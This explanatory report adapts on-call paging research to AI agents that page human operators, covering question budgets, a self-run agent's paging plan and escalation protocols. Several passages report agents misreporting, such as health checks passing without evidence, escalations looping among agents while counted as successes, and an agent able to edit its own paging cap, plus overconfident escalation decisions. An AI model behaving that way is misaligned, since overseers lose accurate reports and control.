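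Google prefers to split a large enough rotation between two sites in different time zones, with at least six engineers at each, because night shifts harm people's health. It compensates engineers for out-of-hours work with money or time off, but caps the compensation at a share of salary, which discourages them from taking on too many shifts for the money.

Very quiet services are also a problem, because engineers who rarely handle an incident can become overconfident or lose confidence, and they discover what they don't know only when something breaks. Google wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, which limits the size of a team. A 13-week quarter with two on-call places a week has room for 26 engineers to be on call once or 13 to be on call twice. Google's teams also practice by acting out past incidents in an exercise called "Wheel of Misfortune", and Zalando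 introduced practice sessions for the same purpose when its shifts became too calm.

### The Connection team

Google's workbook uses a hypothetical example to explain how to reduce pager load: the Connection team, which runs the load balancers that receive users' traffic. Because the team isn't real, the example doesn't show that Google's advice works.

The team's limit is two paging incidents per shift, but for the past year it has regularly had five. Each incident takes six hours of work, so five add up to 30 hours in a 12-hour shift. Engineers stop the immediate harm but seldom have time to fix the causes, and some have left for quieter teams.

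Google adds that a third of the shifts are over budget. Shifts within the budget have at most two incidents, so if the average is five, the over-budget shifts would have to average at least 11. The team would need to know what happens in those shifts before deciding what to fix.

The team already pages only for symptoms and bases its thresholds on its SLO, so deleting bad alerts won't help much. Google looks for the load in three places:

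- **Bugs in production.** The team opens a tracking bug for every outage. The records show that human error is the second most common cause of new bugs, because engineers make complex changes partly by hand. The team decides to automate those changes, so that software can check them first.
- **Alerting.** Anyone may write a new alert, but the whole team reviews it. The alert then runs for about a week without paging anyone, perhaps by emailing its author. The number of times it fires shows how much of the pager budget it would use.
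- **Human processes.** Engineers look for the root cause of every page. If they dismiss a page as "transient", the same bug will probably page a colleague later.

Some pages are outside the team's control. When congestion in Google's internal network makes a probe fail, the engineer can only pass the problem to the network team. If another team's software causes too many pages, Google's engineers can in extreme cases "give back the pager", and that team's developers then take all the pages until the service improves. This rarely happens, because the two teams can usually reduce the load together.

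Google recommends discussing the 21-day average of pager load at regular meetings and filing a ticket for managers when the average passes a warning level. Evernote reviews its on-call load every month and discusses what to do when the load exceeds its budget.

### When a repair pays for itself

The workbook includes a calculation for deciding whether to fix a recurring problem. If a permanent fix takes 120 working hours and each page takes four hours to handle properly, the fix breaks even after 30 pages (120 ÷ 4).

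After a month, repairing a fault that pages someone every night has saved as much work as it took. For a weekly fault, this takes about seven months. If the repair prevents only half the pages, it takes twice as long. This calculation leaves out lost sleep and harm to users, so it understates the value of repairs.

It also fails if engineers don't handle pages properly. If an engineer on the early Gmail team could nudge the scheduler in five minutes and go back to bed, a 120-hour repair would have to prevent 1,440 pages to break even. When pages are quick to answer, a permanent fix can look like a waste of time, even if the pages are disrupting people's sleep.

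### Barteneva's surveys: page counts and satisfaction

Google's limit implies that engineers are better off with fewer pages. Barteneva (2020), in *Study of Human Factors and Team Culture to Improve Pager Fatigue*, looked for that pattern in an organization of about 200 engineers in teams of 10 to 20. The engineers rated their satisfaction with being on call and described their experience. The number of pages didn't correlate with their satisfaction.

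Barteneva then shadowed teams that were satisfied despite getting many pages. She found that their engineers had autonomy and could change the system where it mattered most. In her view, an engineer who gets two pages can be miserable without the power to change anything, while another who gets 20 can thrive on making lasting improvements.

A year later, *Improving On-call Fatigue* (Barteneva, 2021) described a survey of about 240 engineers, which Barteneva repeated after a year with a larger group. The initial results again pointed to team culture, autonomy and the power to drive change. The 200 engineers and the 240 probably come from the same survey, although neither account links them. The question, method and dates match. The larger survey was over by September 2021, so the survey of 240 took place by about September 2020, shortly before the book with the figure of 200 came out. It is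 safer to treat the two accounts as one study than as two that confirm each other.

The study is weak evidence against limiting pages. Barteneva gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't report how many pages the teams received. If most teams had a manageable number, a few more or fewer might make no difference. She describes shadowing only busy, satisfied teams, so unhappy teams may have had some of the same habits. People can also enjoy work that exhausts them, so a satisfied team isn't necessarily rested.

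### Burnout among incident responders

The psychologist Christina Maslach divides burnout into exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of being ineffective, according to the abstract of *The Science of On-Call Burnout* (Kalache, 2026). An engineer may dislike being on call without having any of these.

Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, studied 35 security incident responders, using their own reports about their jobs and records of their digital activity. Nineteen (54%) were burned out. Even if the sample were random, the share among all responders could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

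Burnout was associated with heavier workloads, limited control, poor teamwork and too little recognition. The burned-out responders often worked more than 40 hours a week and slept badly. They also had more email, meetings and contact with colleagues after hours. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a review of research on burnout in security work, reports that Nepal and colleagues identified the unpredictable timing of incidents as a leading source of stress.

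These results support both Google and Barteneva, since workload and lack of control were each linked to burnout, but they don't show what causes it. Long hours may burn people out, but burned-out people may also work more slowly and finish later. Responders with little control may also have more work, which could explain their burnout.

### Does the number of calls matter?

Occupational-health researchers have tried to separate the effects of the number of calls from those of waiting for them. In *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015) surveyed 157 Dutch employees who were on call away from their workplace, about a fifth of them specialists such as engineers and IT staff. Neither the employees' hours on call nor the number of calls was related to fatigue, conflict between work and home, or difficulty doing the job when called.

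People who found it more stressful to have no control over whether a call would come reported more fatigue and more conflict with home life, even after Ziebertz and colleagues allowed for age, workload, autonomy and support from supervisors. The link was modest, as all five measures of how people experienced being on call, including this stress, together explained an additional 6.8% of the differences in fatigue.

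Three-quarters of the participants averaged two calls or fewer per on-call period, which is within Google's limit for a shift, although the highest average was 30. Participants estimated these averages from memory, and some gave impossible answers. Everyone answered only once, so tired people may simply find uncertainty more stressful.

Studies of people with heavier duties suggest that quantity matters. *Burnout in medical residents* found that each additional on-call shift per month was associated with 2.7 times the odds of burnout. At that rate, a resident with a 20% chance of burnout would have about a 40% chance with one more monthly shift. But the study counted shifts, not calls, and doctors' on-call duties are mostly at night, according to Ziebertz and colleagues.

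*Drivers, processes, and outcomes related to burnout and moral injury*, a review of research on public safety workers, summarizes one study that linked burnout to having more than 20 calls a week and another that linked it to inadequate breaks between calls. In a third study, however, burnout fell as workloads rose, especially work with patients. All of these findings are correlations.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, a pilot study in a sleep laboratory. Researchers told people who were already in bed that they were "on call" and should react to sounds. Compared with a control condition, people slept for a smaller share of the night, woke more often and lay awake longer, whether or not the researchers played any sounds. Because the researchers controlled the instruction, they could conclude that it disturbed people's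 sleep.

The participants didn't rate their sleep as worse, although those in an earlier experiment of the same kind did. People may therefore underestimate how much being on call affects them, and a satisfaction survey like Barteneva's could miss the effect. However, burnout develops over a long time and is different from a disturbed night in a laboratory.

If the result holds outside the laboratory, being on call still strains engineers when no pages arrive. That supports Google's cap on time spent on call, because a limit on incidents can't prevent that strain.

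### What industry surveys measure

NeuBird AI's *New Study Finds Alert Fatigue Has Become a Production Reliability Risk* (2026) reports a survey of 1,039 people in reliability and IT operations, conducted that February. Nearly 40% of organizations said that more than a quarter of their on-call engineers showed symptoms of incident-related burnout. Because the 40% is a share of organizations, the share of engineers with symptoms could be far lower.

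Executives and managers also made up 60% of the survey's sample, so many respondents were judging other people's symptoms. In the same survey, 74% of executives said their organization used AI to manage incidents, compared with only 39% of practitioners. Similarly, Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* found that managers were more likely than individual engineers to say AI had reduced repetitive work. Managers could be just as wrong about burnout, especially since, as Kalache points out, people tend to tell them that everything is fine.

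NeuBird AI, which sells software for handling incidents, doesn't give the wording of the burnout question in its announcement. DORA, a Google research program on software development, publishes the exact wording for a 2025 survey in *Survey Questions*. It asked people how far they had felt burned out, cynical or ineffective in the last three months, and whether their feelings about work had harmed the rest of their lives. These questions are about people's own experience and cover all three parts of Maslach's definition, but they concern work in general, so the answers can't show how much of the burnout comes from being on call.

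### A daily question budget for 20 agents

None of this research measured how questions from AI agents affect people. An operator can still set a limit as Google does, by dividing the time available by the time each item takes. Google's limit of two would make no sense for these questions, because a typical one takes minutes to answer, while Google's rule assumes six hours per incident.

Suppose an operator works eight hours a day and has 20 agents. The budget rests on three assumptions:

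- She spends at most a quarter of her day, or two hours, on the agents' questions. This borrows Google's 25% cap and leaves time to check results and do her own work.
- A question takes six minutes. She needs four to read the background and answer, and two to get back to what she was doing.
- Each agent does four tasks a day and asks one question per task.

Two hours is enough for 20 questions, or one per agent. But the agents ask 80, which would take all eight hours. To stay within two hours, she has to get them down to one question for every four tasks.

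The budget is very sensitive to the time per question:

| Time per question | Questions a day | Questions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 60 | 3 a day |
| 6 minutes | 20 | 1 a day |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 2 every five days |

She should therefore spend a few days timing how long real questions take her to answer before setting a limit. An agent that summarizes the background and lists the options may save her more time than one that asks half as often but leaves her to read its log.

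*Overworked or overwhelmed*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports Microsoft's finding that people get an average of 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day. Twenty questions would add little to that count, but each one needs a decision, while many emails can be skimmed or ignored.

As with incidents, the average number of questions has to be below the daily limit. If questions arrive at random, an average of 14 a day keeps her within a limit of 20 on about 95% of days. If they come in bursts because several agents run into the same problem, her average needs to be lower. Following Google, she can count a burst with one cause as one question, as long as a single answer settles it.

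Answering in batches would save time. If she answers all 20 questions in four sittings, one every two hours, she loses eight minutes to switching instead of 40, and the total falls from 120 minutes to 88. But each agent waits an hour on average. If the agents have nothing else to do while they wait, they lose 20 hours between them, an eighth of their working day. That may be fine for most questions, but urgent ones should still interrupt her.

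### Nights with 20 agents

Pages at night need a much stricter limit. If 20 agents with unrelated problems each page their operator one night a month, they will wake her on about half of all nights. For her to be woken no more than one night a week, each agent can page her at night only about once every four months.

Before she lets agents page her for a new kind of problem, she can test the paging rule the way Google's teams test a new alert. For a week or more, the software records each time it would have paged her and puts the message in the morning digest instead. If the rule would have woken her three times, it needs revising.

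An operator who works alone and can be paged by agents every night is on call 100% of the time, four times Google's other limit of 25%. Given the sleep laboratory result, she may sleep worse even on nights when no agent pages her. She would probably do better to allow pages on only one or two nights a week and schedule risky work for those nights. On other nights, the agents could do only work that she can undo or that can wait until morning, and her phone could stay off.

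Too few questions can also be a bad sign, since the agents may be guessing. Just as Google keeps its engineers in practice, the operator could each week review a few decisions the agents made without asking her.

### Power to change the agents' instructions

Barteneva's findings suggest that an operator will mind questions less if she can do something about them, which usually means changing the agents' instructions. If rewriting an instruction takes 30 minutes and answering a question takes six, the rewrite recovers that time once it has prevented five questions.

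If one agent asks the question once a week, the change becomes worthwhile after five weeks. With 20 agents that share the instructions and each ask once a week, the question comes up four times every working day, so the change is worthwhile by the second day. A mistake in shared instructions also does more damage. If the operator lets agents delete old price lists and forgets that some are the only record of past prices, all 20 can delete records she needs.

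At 80 questions a day, the number of questions matters more than this power. Answering them takes eight hours however much control the operator has, so the time budget has to come first. Below the limit, control may well matter more, but the evidence is mixed, and "control" means different things in different studies. Barteneva's engineers could fix the system that paged them. In the study by Ziebertz and colleagues, the stress came from not controlling whether a call would come, and general autonomy at work had no clear relation to fatigue. An operator who can edit instructions but may be woken on any night has only the first kind of control.

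The number of questions also shows whether she really has control. If she keeps improving the instructions but gets as many questions a month later, either the agents aren't following them or the questions are about preferences that no rule can anticipate, such as whether a discount should cover gift cards. A 21-day average, which Google uses to measure pager load, would show the trend despite busy days.

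Some operators can't change the instructions because another team in their company wrote them. Like the Connection team when the network was congested, they can only pass the problem on. If an agent exceeds its question budget for several weeks, the company could let them return it to the team that configured it. That team would then have to answer the agent's questions until it had fixed the instructions.

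## Bob, a software agent that pages its operator

Erik Bjäreholt, a programmer, built an AI agent called Bob on gptme, his open-source software for running agents. According to its GitHub profile, Bob has run around the clock on its own server since September 2025, writing code and publishing blog posts.

By May 2026 Bob was also watching gptme cloud, a hosted service that had no real customers yet. Bob detected incidents, followed runbooks and recorded what happened in a ledger. If an incident needed Erik, Bob could only add an entry to the ledger, which Erik wouldn't see until he opened his laptop. *When to Page the Human* (Bob, 2026) set out a plan for reaching him sooner.

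### Red, yellow and green

Like Evernote, Bob separates severity from urgency. It chooses the channel based on how quickly an incident needs a response, and sorts incidents into three classes. Quiet hours run from 22:00 to 07:00, Stockholm time.

| Class | What qualifies | Channel | In quiet hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Irreversible harm or harm to customers, such as leaked data or wrong bills | Text message | No change |
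| Yellow, visible to customers | Errors that Bob or Erik can reverse | Email and a message on Discord, a chat service, then a text after 15 minutes without an acknowledgement | No change |
| Yellow, not visible to customers | Repeated minor failures | As above | Waits until 07:00 |
| Green | Information only | Daily digest | Daily digest |

The definitions of red and yellow overlap. Harm to customers makes an incident red, but an error that customers can see is yellow if it is reversible, so a failed login could be either. Bob texts the operator at once about a red incident, but spends the first 15 minutes of a yellow one on email and chat, which probably won't wake anyone at night. On a service with a 99.99% availability target, a total outage classed as yellow would use up more than the downtime allowed for three months before Bob sent a text.

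Bob could also ignore quiet hours for yellow incidents if Erik's phone activity suggested that he was awake. It left this option off until it had a week of data on how often that guess was wrong.

### A data leak at 03:00 and a failed deployment at 15:00

A data leak is irreversible, so it is red, and Bob's post estimates that Erik has to be working on it within 15 minutes. Under the plan, the night could go like this:

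- **03:00:** Bob sends a text, despite the quiet hours.
- **03:02:** Erik replies "ack" with the incident's number. Bob records the time, the channel and his reply, and sends nothing more about the incident.
- **04:02:** If Erik hasn't started on a repair, Bob adds a note to the ledger but doesn't page him again.

The leak may continue all this time, because Bob stops when an incident is beyond its authority. Tian Pan warns in *When No One Answers the Escalation* (2026), an essay on tianpan.co, that an agent waiting for a person may have left an operation half finished, with the risk growing as it waits. Erik could reduce the harm by letting Bob take the service offline during a leak, because he can restore the service in the morning but can't recover leaked data.

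Bob's post gives a failed deployment on a staging server, a private copy of the service for testing changes, as an example of a problem that can wait until morning. Under the rules, however, if the failure is yellow and happens at 15:00, Erik gets an email and a Discord message right away and a text at 15:15 if he hasn't answered. The same failure at 03:00 would wait until 07:00. In the afternoon, it would wait only if Bob classed it as green. A simple correction would be for Bob to ask at all hours, not only at night, whether a customer is experiencing the problem now.

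### What the page contains

Bob's pages have a fixed format, so that Erik can decide at a glance whether to get up. The heading has at most 80 characters and gives the class, the service and the fault. In the sample page, somebody has changed a security key and the website now rejects every login. The lines below the heading give:

- the incident's number
- the time Bob detected it
- the diagnosis
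- what Bob has done
- a suggested fix
- a link to the ledger
- instructions for acknowledging the page

That is seven lines, one more than Bob's own limit for text messages.

The line about what Bob has done is especially useful. In the sample, Erik learns from it that Bob has stopped and needs him, so he knows that nobody is working on the problem. The heading is less helpful because it names a fault in the login system, whereas Ewaschuk would lead with the symptom, that nobody can log in. The format also has no line for how many customers are affected or how long the repair can wait. The sample incident happened on the staging server, so those two facts might have shown that it didn't warrant a red label.

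### Should Bob page again after an acknowledgement?

For Bob, an acknowledgement means only that Erik has seen the page, yet Bob sends no more messages about the incident after receiving one. PagerDuty and incident.io take the more cautious approach of offering an acknowledgement timeout, and so does Splunk's paging software, according to *Auto-resolve and Pop-out-of-Ack*.

Bob argues that repeating a page would teach Erik to acknowledge it just to stop the noise, without fixing anything. But Erik has even more reason to do that if one acknowledgement stops the noise for good. A better argument is that repeated pages disturb people who are already dealing with the problem. In PagerDuty Community's *acknowledge button on ios seems to only snooze*, a user complains of being woken ten minutes after acknowledging an incident. Other users want the reminder. In *How to re-alert on acknowedged alert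 after incident remains unresolved*, cloaked1 (2025) asks how to switch it on.

The weak point in Bob's plan is the follow-up note, which goes into the ledger that Erik doesn't read until he opens his laptop. If he falls asleep after acknowledging the leak, he may hear nothing more until the daily digest. Less urgent requests to Erik can also go unanswered for a long time. *Zero NOOPs With Everything Blocked* (Bob, 2026) reported that all nine of Bob's active tasks had been waiting for Erik for more than 15 days. They included code to review and a document to sign, so the delays are little evidence of how he would respond to an emergency.

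Some invented figures show when a second page is worthwhile. Suppose the leak costs $500 an hour and Erik would otherwise discover his mistake at 07:00. If he has forgotten, a second page at 04:02 saves about three hours of the leak, or $1,500.

| What Erik is doing at 04:02 | Chance | Effect of a second page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has forgotten the leak | 5% | Saves $1,500 | $75 saved |
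| He has fixed it and gone back to bed without closing the incident | 20% | Wakes him, at a cost of $60 | $12 lost |
| He is working on it | 75% | Interrupts him, at a cost of $2 | $1.50 lost |

The second page is worth sending even if Erik forgets only 1% of the time. A second page for a yellow incident that costs $5 an hour isn't worth sending. Bob waits four hours after an acknowledgement before repeating a yellow page, so if Erik acknowledged one at 01:00, the 05:00 repeat would save at most $10.

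Bob should therefore page again about red incidents if the fault is still there. The plan already requires Bob to check whether Erik has started work, since Bob writes the note only if he hasn't. The same check could trigger one more text. Erik could prevent an unnecessary text by saying in his reply how long he expects to take.

In *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page*, an agent summarizes an alert in a chat channel and ends with "Acknowledged". The incident commander reads this and goes back to sleep, and nobody owns the incident for 41 minutes. Pan proposes separating two meanings of "acknowledge". Anyone, including software, could report having received a page, but only an authorized person on the rotation could claim ownership and stop the escalation.

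That distinction would also fix a flaw in Bob's plan, which can count a change in Erik's location as an acknowledgement. Erik could silence a page about a data leak just by leaving the house with his phone in his pocket. Email replies also count, so unless Bob filters them, an automatic out-of-office message could acknowledge a page that nobody has read.

### The cap of three

Bob may escalate an incident at most three times in 24 hours. This protects Erik from a stuck runbook that sends a page on every retry. After the third escalation, Bob mutes the incident and opens a new critical one to warn that the escalation system has reached its limit.

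The cap sets no minimum interval between texts. If a runbook retried every minute, all three texts could go out by 03:02, and Erik might sleep through them all. Sending them 15 minutes apart would give him until 03:30 to notice one. The warning doesn't solve this, because only Erik can receive it.

The cap also applies to each incident separately. If a bug opened a new incident every five minutes, Bob could send 36 escalations an hour without breaking the rule. In *The Agent Paged Me at 3 AM*, Pan recommends counting everything an agent has sent to the same person in the last 24 hours, with separate limits for pages and quieter messages. When an agent reaches a limit, it should still be able to queue the message for the morning. Erik would need to reserve some pages for red incidents, or too many other pages in one evening could use up the limit and block the text about a leak.

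### What was running in May 2026

Much of this was only a plan. Bob could receive text messages but not send them, so the leak at 03:00 could not have triggered the text that the red class depends on. Bob reported yellow incidents by email and Discord, with no follow-up text if Erik didn't answer. Acknowledgement by location was switched off.

Bob tested the two working channels with a synthetic yellow incident every few days and checked that the messages went out within 30 seconds. After a week without problems, it could start sending texts. But a week includes only two or three of these tests. If one message in four failed to arrive, three tests in a row would still succeed 42% of the time.

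Synthetic incidents also can't show whether Bob notices real ones. *Three Monitors That Lied To Me Today* (Bob, 2026), published four days before the plan, describes three of Bob's health checks that had reported success without good evidence. One, meant to confirm that a program was keeping records, found none across 17,637 conversations but passed because the records folder existed. Bob gave another check a third result, "can't tell". A paging plan needs a rule for that result as well, since a check with no data on customers' logins may be missing an outage.

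Bob doesn't appear to have published anything since about how well the plan worked.

### Who may let an agent wake people

Erik owns the agent and receives its pages, so he can decide how often it may wake him. In a company, the engineer who connects an agent to the paging system may not be the one it wakes. Pan points out that a review of such a connection usually covers the agent's technical access, but not when or how often it should page someone.

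Pan wants the owner of the on-call schedule to approve which agents may page its engineers, for what severity and how often. The owner should be able to withdraw permission in under a minute, and an engineer woken by a page should be able to look up which agent sent it and why.

The essay's main example is an agent that treats a missing acknowledgement as another problem. After five minutes it pages the engineer again and adds her manager, and within 20 minutes it has paged several more people about a temporary fault. Pan names no company and gives no figures, so the example shows how such a loop could happen but not how often it does.

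Pan concludes that software outside the language model should enforce the limits, because a model can lose track of instructions in its prompt. Bob designed its own paging rules and writes code to improve itself. If it can edit the code that contains the cap, a faulty change could remove the cap. Erik could set a second limit in his account with the text-message provider, protected by a password Bob doesn't have.

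Pan also suggests that a person approve the first page of any new kind. Waiting for approval would be dangerous during a data leak, which may well be the first of its kind, so Erik should approve pages about leaks in advance.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how these powers are divided in daily use. Claude is the first responder when the company's system for testing and releasing code fails. An administrator gave it access to the team's tools, but the engineers keep its instructions in shared files that they can all edit, so the people Claude may page can change the rules for paging them. Under one sample rule, Claude pages the on-call engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned deployment. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the pages were unnecessary.

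The team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, leaves more to the engineer. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. that an agent diagnosed in under 14 minutes. The on-call engineer then decided whether to escalate.

Boris Tane, who has founded a company to sell the idea, proposes that agents answer every alert and page a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automating a control system with extremely complex software. If alerts reach people only through the agent, a fault in the agent can keep every alert from reaching them. A team that adopts Tane's proposal should keep at least one simple rule that bypasses the agent, such as paging a person when users' requests have been failing for ten minutes. Erik needs a similar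 rule to page him when Bob has stopped.

### Roles instead of names

Bob's plan refers to Erik by name. In *The OOO Auto-Reply Your Agent Did Not Read*, Pan argues that an agent should address a role, such as "on-call engineer", and let scheduling software find the person who holds it. Otherwise the agent may keep contacting someone who changed teams months ago. In Pan's opening example, an agent messages a person on vacation, then thanks the automatic reply and tries again a dozen times. Pan wants the software to check calendars and out-of-office messages first, and move on to the next person if necessary.

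For now, a page sent to any role at gptme cloud would reach Erik, but using roles would still let him hand over to someone else for a week without rewriting Bob's rules. Quiet hours could also be set for whoever holds the role. If Erik flew to San Francisco, Bob's fixed quiet hours would run from 13:00 to 22:00 local time and leave his whole night unprotected.

A role is useful only if somebody has agreed to fill it. In *The Human Escalation Path Nobody Staffed* (2026), Pan calculates that an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day and escalates 5% of them sends people 500 requests. At six minutes each, these would take 50 hours a day, or two hours each for 25 people.

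Software can also take over a role without anyone noticing. Pan (2026), in *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent*, describes an agent whose requests for human help went to a support queue that the support team had since handed to another agent. That second agent passed difficult cases to a third, which sent them back to the queue when it was unsure. Every transfer counted as a success, although no person had handled any of the cases that auditors checked.

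As a remedy, Pan proposes measuring the share of escalations in which a person took a recorded action. Bob could calculate this share from its ledger, which already stores how Erik acknowledged each page, but it would have to exclude automatic replies and changes in the location of Erik's phone.

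## Protocols and interfaces for agents that need an answer

An acknowledgement stops Bob's pages, but an agent that has asked a question needs the answer, attached to the right task, and a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Three designs from 2026 deal with this. One gives the question a deadline and a default answer, another stops the agent until somebody with authority replies, and the third leaves the question on the operator's screen.

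### CHAP: a question with a deadline and a default

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard set of messages for people and agents who share work. A central program, the Coordinator, checks each message, passes it on and adds it to a permanent log. One kind of message, called a whisper, is a short question that an agent asks partway through a task. An example with a company's human resources (HR) chatbot shows how it works:

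1. An employee asks whether the parental leave rules cover adoption. The policy document doesn't say.
2. The bot sends the HR team a whisper with three options: treat adoption like a birth, treat it differently, or decide case by case. The default is "case by case", and the deadline is 17:00.
3. Someone in HR taps "yes-same", which takes about 30 seconds. If nobody had answered by 17:00, the default would have applied.
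4. The choice goes back to the bot's program, which continues with the task. It also saves the answer, so the bot can quote it to the next employee who asks.

The program saves an answer only if a person gave it, so a default can't become company policy. But a careless tap can still be saved as policy, which would misinform every later employee too. That mistake would be easy to make here because one option is labeled "no-different", which could mean "no, adoption is different" or "no different from a birth". Fixed options are quick to answer, and software can act on them without interpreting a sentence, but somebody has to check their wording.

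The sample deadline also falls on a Sunday, when HR may not be working, and the example lists no other contact. An escalation policy would help.

Questions with options are already in use. In one session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, Claude Code pauses to ask which workflow the user prefers and lists the choices. CHAP adds a deadline and a default to such questions.

An agent using CHAP can also abstain by declining to decide and giving a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. The Coordinator then passes the decision to a suitable person or group. Without this message, colleagues might not be able to tell an agent that has declined from one that has crashed. The reason also suggests what help the agent needs, such as a manager if it lacks authority or perhaps only a document if it lacks evidence.

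CHAP's shift handover comes directly from on-call work. In one example, a support manager starts a shift at 3:00 a.m. and spends 20 minutes piecing together the night's events from a chat thread of 200 messages. With CHAP, the outgoing manager sends a single message with a note on each of three open tickets, including a warning that an agent's draft reply quotes an outdated shipping policy. When the new shift accepts the handover, the Coordinator reassigns the tickets. People write the notes in both of the paper's handover examples, although an agent could write them too.

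CHAP has working implementations in two programming languages. Both handle all 39 request types and pass the same tests. The HR bot and the support team are illustrations, and Shahid and colleagues leave studies of real use for later.

### The five-plane architecture: an agent that stops until somebody decides

In CHAP's example, the bot chooses to ask. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives that choice to software outside the agent. One layer, or "plane", checks each step the agent proposes against the company's rules. The other four enforce the decision on the network, in the identity system, on devices and in the data. The checking software can allow the step, change or delay it, pause the agent, reduce its permissions, undo earlier steps or escalate to a higher authority.

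Suppose a bank's customer service agent is about to transfer $4,000:

1. Just before the money leaves, the software finds that the bank can't reverse the transfer, so the rules require explicit approval.
2. It saves the agent's current state, suspends the agent and sends a request to an approver.
3. The approver accepts or refuses the transfer, or attaches a condition such as a lower amount.
4. The agent resumes from its saved state and follows that decision.

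If nobody replies, the agent stays suspended. Tallam defines a pause with an optional timeout and a delay with a deadline, but an escalation with neither. Staying suspended protects the bank from an unapproved payment, although the customer's rent may be late. A bank that used this design would need an escalation policy to find a second approver.

The software applies fixed rules, so an overconfident agent can't skip the question. Tallam also ties approval to what an action does, whichever tool the agent uses. Inviting an outsider to a meeting reveals the meeting's details much as an email would, so one rule about sending information outside the company covers both. Similarly, an agent can't avoid the approval required for a large refund by splitting it into several small credits.

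Tallam built only the decision-making part and tested it with simulated agents. A decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. In 5,000 random chains of delegation, no agent gained more authority than whoever had delegated to it. Tallam did not test the approval step on people and lists the design of that step as an open problem. Tallam also warns that approvers will rubber-stamp requests if they get too many with too little context.

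*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) also lets developers place checkpoints in an application's specification, where work pauses for permission or clarification. Its prototype demonstrates human oversight and other parts of the design.

### Calm Agent: a question that waits on the screen

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is about small tasks that run alongside a person's main work. The user can delegate a goal in words, adjust the task with a control such as a pause button, or check its progress. All three use one saved record of the task's goal, limits, current state, available actions and history.

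Their desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. Suppose a writer asks Orvlet to show a colleague's local time but doesn't say where the colleague lives:

1. Orvlet marks the task as needing input and shows a short question at the edge of the screen. The cursor stays in the manuscript.
2. Ten minutes later, the writer finishes a paragraph and looks at the question.
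3. She types "London". Orvlet attaches the reply to the same task, so she doesn't have to explain again what she wanted, and the clock appears.

The question has no deadline or default, because nothing bad happens while it waits. Orvlet removes the notice once she has read or dismissed it, so if she reads the question and goes back to writing, she may forget to answer, much as an engineer can acknowledge a page and fall asleep. An operator who is in bed also won't see a question on a desktop screen.

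Jin and colleagues want urgent decisions to produce stronger signals, but they leave open how to coordinate requests from several tasks. They demonstrate Orvlet with music, clocks, a software project's popularity count and share prices, but report no user tests.

The three designs keep different parts of on-call practice:

| Design | Keeps | Adds | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAP | Response deadlines, shift handovers, a record of events | An answer that software can act on, a safe default, reasons for abstaining | The default applies |
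| Five-plane architecture | Escalation to somebody with authority | A saved state from which the agent resumes, and answers that change the action | The agent stays suspended |
| Calm Agent | Dashboards, and quiet treatment of what can wait | A question attached to its task, with a way to answer it there | The question waits |

### A simple rule for when to ask

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a simple rule for escalating to a person. The agent should ask if any of these is true:

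- Its confidence is below a threshold.
- The action is irreversible.
- The cost exceeds a limit.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Respondents who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money were more likely to want it to check in about overruns.

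The first condition works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs:

- threshold = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

At the threshold, going ahead and asking cost the same. Suppose one of the online shop's agents decides 100 small refund claims. A wrong decision costs $40 to put right, and a question costs the owner $2 while she is at her desk, so the threshold is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. She can correct any decision later and the amounts are below her limit, so only the agent's confidence can trigger a question. The agent is right about 99% of the 60 easy claims and 70% of the 40 hard ones. If the owner's own answers are always right, the results are:

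| The agent's confidence | Questions | Expected mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 99% on easy claims, 70% on hard ones | 40 | 0.6 | $104 |
| Too high: 97% on hard claims | 0 | 12.6 | $504 |
| Too low: 90% on easy claims | 100 | 0 | $200 |

The overconfident agent costs almost five times as much as the accurate one, but at first it is the easiest to work with because it never asks anything.

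The threshold should be lower if the person can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar formula for an agent that hands its task to a more capable one, and includes the chance that the second agent gets it right. If the owner is right only 90% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 95% to 85%. The paper's threshold also rises with the amount of work left, because handing over early saves the first agent more effort, but a person who only answers a question doesn't save the agent that work.

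Neither formula includes the option of waiting, so an agent whose owner is asleep should also consider leaving the hard claims until morning.

### How accurate is an agent's confidence?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model predicted the person's choice, then decided whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The models' average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, but the accuracy implied by their choices to act or escalate ranged from 76% to 97%. They were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

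The models also differed in how cautious they were. When the researchers gave them an accuracy figure for similar cases, two models escalated half the time when the figure was about 54%, while four others still escalated at least half the time when it was 91%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones, so an operator who switches models could suddenly get far more or far fewer questions.

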